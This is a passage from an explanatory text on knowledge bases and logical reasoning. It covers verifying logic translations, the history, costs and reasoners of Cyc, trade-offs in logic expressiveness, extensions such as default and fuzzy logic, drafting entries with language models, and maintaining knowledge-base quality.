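Formula:          ∀x ( Employee(x) ∧ FullTime(x) ∧ months(x) ≥ 12 → Entitled(x) )
Back in English:  Every full-time employee with at least 12 months' service is entitled.
Formula again:    ∀x ( Employee(x) ∧ FullTime(x) ∧ months(x) ≥ 12 → Entitled(x) )
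```

Z3 compares the two formulas with each other but not with the handbook, so if only the first of the three translations is wrong, the formulas match and the error always passes. Amrollahi and colleagues acknowledge this limit and give the example of a condition that is dropped in the first translation and never restored. The test probably catches some errors because a rule that is hard to translate is likely to be mistranslated more than once.

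Having several models translate the original text, as Amazon's service does, avoids this weakness, but the models can still misread the same sentence. Suppose each of three models misreads one sentence in ten. If their mistakes are independent, all three will misread only one sentence in 1,000. But if half of the mistakes come from confusing wording that misleads every model, all three will misread about one sentence in 20, and they may well produce the same wrong formula.

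A test case can also contain the same error as the formula it checks. In one of Raza and Milic-Frayling's examples, GPT-3.5 translated "Fiona is quiet" as "Fiona is not quiet" in both the formula and the test case, so the test passed.

A person who knows what the text means can check the translation against the original. *LeanSide* (Guo, Kothari and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks students' mathematical proofs in Lean and shows them in ordinary language how it interpreted each step. A translator may silently correct a student's mistake and then report that the step is valid, but the student can see that the interpretation differs from what they wrote.

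A personnel manager who saw "Every full-time employee" next to "Only full-time employees" could catch the reversed rule in the same way, without reading any logic. The manager would need to check a stored rule only once, but the system translates each employee's question separately, so it would have to show the employee its interpretation every time.

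## What does it take to build a knowledge base that is broad and fast enough?

The rules about parental leave are few enough for a personnel manager to read in a few minutes, but answering questions about everyday life takes far more knowledge. Each new entry also gives the inference engine more to search. Doug Lenat's Cyc project is the largest attempt to write such knowledge down by hand, and its staff had to give up on general theorem proving to make it fast enough to use.

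### Writing down common sense

Cyc soon outgrew its first plan. The University of Mannheim's lecture slides *Public Knowledge Graphs* (2025) give the original estimate as 350 person-years and 250,000 rules. About five years into the project, *Cyc: Toward Programs with Common Sense* gave a target of around 100 million axioms, which are entries that the system accepts without proof. According to the slides, Cyc had 21 million axioms and rules by 2017 and had cost $120 million, or almost $6 per axiom or rule.

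In 2023, Lenat and Marcus estimated that building Cyc had taken 2,000 person-years, the equivalent of 50 people working for four decades. Yuxi Liu, in the essay *Cyc*, gives totals of 30 million rules and $200 million. At 2,000 working hours a year, that is about eight minutes per entry. Lenat's team had once estimated 80 minutes for a single rule, including discussion and testing. At that rate, 30 million rules would have taken 20,000 person-years, so most entries must have been much quicker to write. For example, a lightly trained specialist could enter up to 100 simple facts an hour into a database on terrorism that Cycorp, Lenat's company, built in the 2000s.

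Cyc's staff looked for knowledge that writers leave out. One of Lenat and Marcus's examples is "The horse was led into the barn while its head was still wet." Readers take "its" to mean the horse's, but if "roof" replaces "head", they take it to mean the barn's. To capture the difference, a staff member would write that horses have heads, that barns don't, and that barns have roofs. The staff member would then make each statement as general as possible while keeping it normally true, for example by changing "horses" to "animals", and would add that an animal normally has only one head, keeps it for life and does not share it.

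Generalizing saved an enormous amount of work. To conclude that Bullwinkle the Moose is not Mickey Mouse, Cyc needs to know that no moose is a mouse. Separate statements for the 10,000 most common kinds of living thing would take on the order of 100 million entries. The team instead connected Cyc to the standard biological classification and added one rule. In the notation used so far, with every group counted as a subgroup of itself, it comes to this:

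```
∀A ∀B ( Group(A) ∧ Group(B) ∧ ¬Subgroup(A, B) ∧ ¬Subgroup(B, A)
        → Disjoint(A, B) )
```

If neither group contains the other, Cyc assumes that they have no members in common.

Lenat and Marcus report that larger teams usually produced less in total than smaller ones, partly because their entries fitted together less well.

### Exceptions and contexts

Almost every rule in Cyc holds only by default, and Cyc can store an exception for one individual or a whole class. For example, teachers today spend most of their time sitting, but gym teachers don't. A particular gym teacher might, except while recovering from an injury.

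Default rules can support opposite conclusions, so Cyc collects arguments for and against each answer and applies further rules to choose between them. Suppose Fred is a Spaniard who lives in Vitoria. Most Spaniards speak mainly Spanish at home, but in Lenat and Marcus's example most residents of Vitoria speak mainly Basque. Cyc ranks the argument about Vitoria higher because it is more specific.

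The risk of error grows with the length of an argument, and Cyc often produces arguments with a hundred steps. If each step were right 99% of the time and the errors were independent, all hundred would be right only 37% of the time. Many steps, such as arithmetic, are far more reliable, but a long chain of usually true rules still needs checking against other evidence.

Cyc keeps conflicting claims apart by storing them in separate contexts, which its staff call microtheories. It can name several Jedi in the *Star Wars* context and answer that there are none in the real-world context. Contexts also reduce repetition, because entries in the 2023 context don't each have to begin with "In the year 2023". A narrow context inherits entries from broader ones. For example, the context for Canadian professional hockey inherits from those for Canadian sports and professional sports.

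Cyc had about 10,000 named contexts in 2023. The engine needs rules for combining them, because a fact and the rule that applies to it may be in different contexts. If Dana's 14 months of service are in this year's staff records and the leave rule is in last year's handbook, the engine can infer Dana's entitlement only if the old rule still applies. *Evaluating CYC* (Davis, 2016) cites a report that the hierarchy of contexts was 50 levels deep in places, and asks whether this was deliberate or simply careless.

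### Why more expressive logic is slower

A richer formal language lets people write down more of what they know, but also gives the engine more ways to combine statements. The table lists four kinds of language, each with a statement that the language above it cannot express.

| Language | Statement | What a program can guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge graph | Dana works in payroll | Fast lookup, even among many millions of relations |
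| Description logic | Every department has a manager who is an employee | A definite answer eventually, but possibly after an impractically long time |
| First-order logic | Anyone in the same department as their manager needs a second approval | A proof eventually if the conclusion follows, but possibly an endless search if it doesn't |
| Higher-order logic | Employees who match in every property on file have the same entitlements | No method finds every conclusion that follows |

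Description logics, the family of languages behind the Web Ontology Language, leave out some combinations of statements so that reasoning always finishes. The table simplifies slightly, because languages differ in what they leave out as well as in how much. Datalog, the rule language in which reasoning always finishes, can express the rule about second approvals but not the one about managers, because it can't state that a manager exists without naming one.

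A search can be endless even when the rules look harmless. Suppose a knowledge base contains the rule that every person has a mother, who is also a person, and someone asks whether it follows that Dana has a pharmacist among her ancestors. A naive engine could go on creating people forever (*m* stands for "mother of"):

```
Person(Dana)
Person(m(Dana))
Person(m(m(Dana)))
Person(m(m(m(Dana))))
...
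```

A reasoner for a description logic can stop here because it can detect that each new person has exactly the same properties as the one before, so another will add nothing. In first-order logic, no such test can detect every endless search. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved this independently in 1936, and logicians therefore call first-order logic undecidable.

A reasoner is not always certain to reach an answer, so a system that must answer in seconds needs a time limit. Even when an answer is certain to come eventually, it can take too long. With 60 independent yes-or-no properties, there are about 10¹⁸ possible combinations, and in the worst case a reasoner may have to work through a large share of them.

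Deriving everything in advance isn't possible either. Lenat and Marcus estimate that a single step of reasoning from Cyc's entries could generate tens of billions of new conclusions, and a few more steps could generate trillions of trillions.

### Cyc's specialized reasoners

Cyc started with a simple language, much like that of today's knowledge graphs. By the late 1980s, Lenat's team had decided this language was too limited and moved to CycL, a higher-order language. But the team assumed at first that it needed only one way of representing knowledge, so it searched in vain for a fast general method of reasoning in CycL. Lenat and Marcus call this assumption a trap, because such a method probably doesn't exist.

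To make Cyc both broad and fast, its team separated what it stores from how it reasons. People write each entry once in CycL, and the system also keeps copies in other forms, each designed for a reasoner that handles one kind of problem. Cyc had 20 of these reasoners in 1989 and more than 1,100 in 2023.

One specialized reasoner handles relations that form chains. To answer "Is Austin in the Milky Way?", a theorem prover might work through dozens of links, from city to state to country and so on. The specialized reasoner stores every pair in the chain in advance and answers with a single lookup. This saves time but uses more memory, since a chain of 20 places has 19 direct links but 190 pairs. Other reasoners solve sets of linear equations, apply the quadratic formula or balance chemical equations.

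When a question arrives, Cyc in effect tries all its reasoners and uses the most efficient one that can make progress. If this leaves a simpler problem, Cyc tries the reasoners on that, and so on until it has an answer or has used up the time allowed. Cyc also interrupts any reasoner that runs longer than expected.

Cyc had a general theorem prover as a last resort. Lenat noticed that it had been timing out for decades, on more than a million queries in a row. Around 2013, his team turned it off. The only effect was that Cyc sometimes ran a little faster.

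The theorem provers in earlier sections did much better, but their search was easier because someone had already picked out the relevant premises, often fewer than 20. Cyc's prover had to find them among millions. Davis points out that a system needs enough rules, but that keeping it from wasting time on the wrong ones is probably harder.

Cyc can also miss a conclusion that follows from its entries if none of its specialized reasoners suits the question, so its failure to find an argument is only weak evidence against a claim. New applications can need new reasoners, so some of the work of building Cyc moved from writing knowledge to writing software. When Cyc is right but too slow, its staff show its reasoning steps to human experts, ask how the experts avoid those steps, and write another program based on the answer.

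### What strict deduction leaves out

Ordinary logic treats every premise as simply true. This works for a rule about 12 months' service, but not for much everyday knowledge. Researchers have developed extensions that handle exceptions, probability, vagueness and change over time.

Default logic, which Reiter introduced in 1980, handles exceptions with rules of the form "if A is true and nothing contradicts B, conclude B". Answer set programming uses a similar idea. Both can leave a conflict unresolved. Suppose full-time employees normally work on Fridays, payroll staff normally don't, and Dana is in both groups. Neither group contains the other, so preferring the more specific rule doesn't help. Default logic allows two sets of conclusions, one for each rule, and somebody has to decide which rule takes priority.

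Probability matters when a fact may be wrong. If Dana's record is 95% likely to be right about full-time work and 98% likely to be right about length of service, there is a 93% chance that both are right, provided the errors are independent. ProbLog, an extension of Prolog, attaches probabilities like these to facts and calculates the probability of an answer. Markov logic networks instead give each first-order rule a weight. The probability of a possible situation is proportional to

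```
exp( w1 × n1 + w2 × n2 + … )
```

where *w1* is the weight of the first rule and *n1* is the number of cases in which the situation obeys it. With a weight of 2, each additional violation makes a situation about 7.4 times less likely, other things being equal, whereas in ordinary logic a single violation makes it impossible. Exact calculation soon becomes impractical because the program has to add up a huge number of situations, so developers usually rely on approximations.

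Vagueness is a different problem. Even someone who knows exactly how long Omar has worked for the company may hesitate to call him a "long-serving" employee. Fuzzy logic gives such statements a degree of truth between 0 and 1. If "Omar is long-serving" is true to degree 0.6 and "Omar is well paid" to degree 0.8, a common rule gives "Omar is long-serving and well paid" the lower figure, 0.6. The numbers and the rule for combining them are conventions that somebody has to choose. A company handbook avoids the vagueness by setting a limit of 12 months' service.

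Facts also change, and a system needs to work out what stays the same. Liu retells an early mistake in which Cyc concluded that a bronze statue was still a statue after someone had melted it into slag. It had been told that bronze stays bronze when it melts, and nobody had added that a statue has to keep its shape. The event calculus deals with change by recording the events that start and end a state. In a simplified Prolog version, the main rule is:

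```
holds(State, Time) :- starts(State, Start), Start =< Time,
                      not ended_between(State, Start, Time).
```

If Omar started full-time work in 2024, the engine assumes he still works full-time until it finds an event that ended that work. This is a closed-world assumption about events, so if his move to part-time work wasn't recorded, the engine gives a wrong answer. Lenat and Marcus describe a less rigid method, in which the probability that a fact still holds declines over time. Someone who owns a house today probably owned it two years ago, but the estimate should fall sharply at an event such as a divorce.

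Each extension requires people to supply more information, such as priorities, probabilities or dates. Combining several extensions also slows reasoning, which is another reason to use only those an application needs.

### What did Cyc achieve?

Outsiders have had little evidence of how well Cyc works. Davis and Marcus, in *Commonsense Reasoning and Commonsense Knowledge in Artificial Intelligence* (2015), complained that nobody had published a systematic evaluation of it. Several organizations had tested it privately but not released their results. Lenat promised Wolfram access several times, but Wolfram never managed to try it, and Lenat eventually told him, "I'm worried you're going to think it's bogus."

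Davis assumed that nearly all of Cyc's entries were true, because people had written them by hand, but it was unknown how much of common sense they covered. Davis proposed a test that would show whether Cyc failed because it lacked the necessary knowledge, had the knowledge but ran out of time, or ranked a bad argument above a good one. If knowledge was missing, the evaluators would also measure how much work it took to add it without making other answers worse.

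Cycorp did not carry out this evaluation publicly. OpenCyc, the free version from 2012, gave outsiders only a partial view because its two million facts, covering about 239,000 concepts, were mostly about which class belongs to which. Few researchers outside the company used Cyc, even when they needed everyday knowledge. Davis reported that the AI community generally considered it "a very elaborate failure", but added that its customers must have been fairly satisfied, since they had paid the bills for 30 years.

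In 2016, a new company called Lucid began selling Cyc more widely. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years' Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes a system for the Cleveland Clinic that was meant to find patients for clinical studies. A doctor could type "Find patients with bacteria after a pericardial window" and get a list of patients with the reasons for choosing each one.

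Lenat later said that the clinic's project had needed about 120,000 new entries, and that 95% of the entries Cyc used to answer the clinic's questions were already in the knowledge base. No independent study has confirmed these figures, which would be good evidence that a broad knowledge base is useful across many projects. Former employees quoted anonymously in Liu's essay said that programmers often wrote special-purpose code to produce results that Lenat believed Cyc had derived from general principles. Liu concludes that Cyc's known commercial uses resemble ordinary expert systems and database integration.

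Lenat died in 2023. Marcus, in *Doug Lenat, 1950-2023*, calls him "light-years ahead" on symbolic AI but acknowledges that many people who know of Cyc consider it a failure. Cycorp's leadership page has a memorial to Lenat. The company now presents itself largely as a supplier of hospital software, and in August 2026 it was still advertising programs to assign billing codes, contest insurers' refusals to pay and predict how long patients will stay. Cycorp's *Hospital Advisor* describes another program that plans patients' care after discharge by automating a case manager's reasoning. Liu asked the company who was running it, how large Cyc was and how it performed on standard tests, but received no reply.

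Cyc's record shows that people can write tens of millions of entries and that specialized programs can reason with them quickly enough for paying customers. It is unknown whether those customers needed the common-sense knowledge or only the entries about their own business.

### Can language models do the writing?

Drafting entries has become cheap enough that a language model's fees are no longer the main obstacle. If a model reads 1,500 tokens of text and instructions for each entry and writes 200, each entry would cost half a cent at Claude Sonnet 5.5's November 2026 prices. Thirty million entries would cost $150,000, compared with $200 million for Cyc.

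Checking the drafts costs far more than producing them. If a person spends one minute on each of 30 million entries, the work takes 500,000 hours, or 250 person-years. At $60 an hour, that comes to $30 million, 200 times the cost of drafting. That is still much cheaper than Cyc, but a minute is enough only for simple facts. Amazon's researchers needed several hours to correct the extracted rules for a single airline's refund policy.

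If entries are not checked, even a small error rate leaves many false ones in a large knowledge base. If 98% of 30 million entries are true, 600,000 are false. A conclusion that depends on ten entries then has an 18% chance of relying on at least one false entry, assuming that errors are independent. If 99.9% of entries are true, the chance is 1%. Most of the recent studies described in earlier sections measured whether a system's answers were right, which does not show how many of its stored entries are true.

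Errors enter the knowledge base in several ways. A model may misread a sentence, or fill a gap from memory and attach a source that doesn't support the entry. It may merge two employees named Dana into one entry, so that one person's 14 months of service entitle the other to leave. It may also store a general rule without the exception that appears ten pages later. Once stored, a false entry looks like any other, and every conclusion the engine draws from it comes with a valid proof.

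Automatic checks catch only some of these errors. A program that rejects names missing from the source text would accept the two Danas, because both names appear there. A reasoner would accept the rule that is missing its exception, unless another entry contradicted it.

A company can save effort by checking rules before facts, because a false leave rule affects everyone, while a false entry about Omar's hours affects only questions about Omar. Checking 1,000 rules at ten minutes each takes about 167 hours. Checking a million facts at one minute each takes about 16,700 hours, so a company might check only a sample of them and correct the others when somebody notices a problem.

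Language models can therefore do most of the typing and much of the work of finding what to add to a knowledge base. If Wolfram is right that common sense doesn't need structured logic underneath, there is also less reason to store it there. Checking entries is easier to justify for records and rules that a company must be able to inspect.

### Keeping it up to date

A knowledge base begins to go out of date as soon as it is finished. If 5% of its facts change each year and nobody updates them, about 14% will be wrong after three years. At that rate, a knowledge base of a million facts needs roughly 50,000 updates a year, or 137 a day.

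Changing a fact can also mean withdrawing conclusions. If the system has stored "Omar is entitled to leave" to save time, it must remove that entry when Omar moves to part-time work, unless another rule also entitles him. A truth maintenance system records the reasons for each derived entry and removes the entry when none of those reasons still holds. Without such records, the system must either derive everything again or risk keeping false conclusions. In Cyc's stored chains of places, one wrong link may likewise make many stored pairs wrong.

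When a new entry appears to contradict an old one, a tool in Cyc alerts the person adding it. Often both entries are true, but at different times or in different places, so that person can move each one into the right context. Danny Hillis, a computer scientist who worked with Lenat in the 1980s, considered logical consistency a mistaken goal. He explains in an interview with Web of Stories, an oral-history site, that knowledge is too complicated to be made consistent. His later system recorded who had made each claim. For example, it stated that a particular person had said Taiwan is a province of China, rather than stating this as fact.

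Recording the source of each statement lets two people disagree without making the knowledge base inconsistent. But the engine cannot conclude that Omar works full-time just from "the payroll office says that Omar works full-time". It needs another rule about whom to believe, and two trusted offices may still disagree. Similarly, when a user asks what is true without specifying a context, the engine has to decide which context to believe.

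Merging vocabularies causes errors that are harder to see. Suppose the payroll department uses "employee" for everyone it pays, including contractors, while the personnel department excludes them. If someone merges the databases and treats the two words as equivalent, the system will classify Lee, a contractor, as an employee. This mistake can be detected if the merged system includes the rule that contractors are not employees. Without that rule, the engine may grant leave to any contractor who meets the other conditions. Davis suspected that Cyc might contain a similar fault, with entries that were each true but used the same symbol in slightly different senses.

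The categories don't have to be ideal. Lenat recalled a Japanese project that divided everything into things with souls and things without, and put large trees in one group and small trees in the other. Its staff then had to state twice that trees need water, which was wasteful but didn't make the answers wrong. Using a vocabulary inconsistently does more damage than using a clumsy one.

Maintainers also have to measure quality as the contents change. Marchesin, Silvello and Alonso (2026), in *Cost-Effective Quality Evaluation for Evolving Knowledge Graphs*, note that most research on quality concentrates on finding reliable sources and documenting how data enter the graph. Checking the entries themselves need not take much work. If 380 of 400 randomly chosen facts are true, the accuracy of the whole graph is probably between 93% and 97%, whether it contains one million facts or 30 million.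 At three minutes per fact, the check takes 20 hours.

A random sample of all the entries in a knowledge base can be used to estimate how many errors there are, but it doesn't find most of them. It also gives a rule behind thousands of answers the same weight as a fact that nobody uses. A company could instead sample the entries that its engine used in last month's answers. It would need a new sample after every large import or change to the rules.
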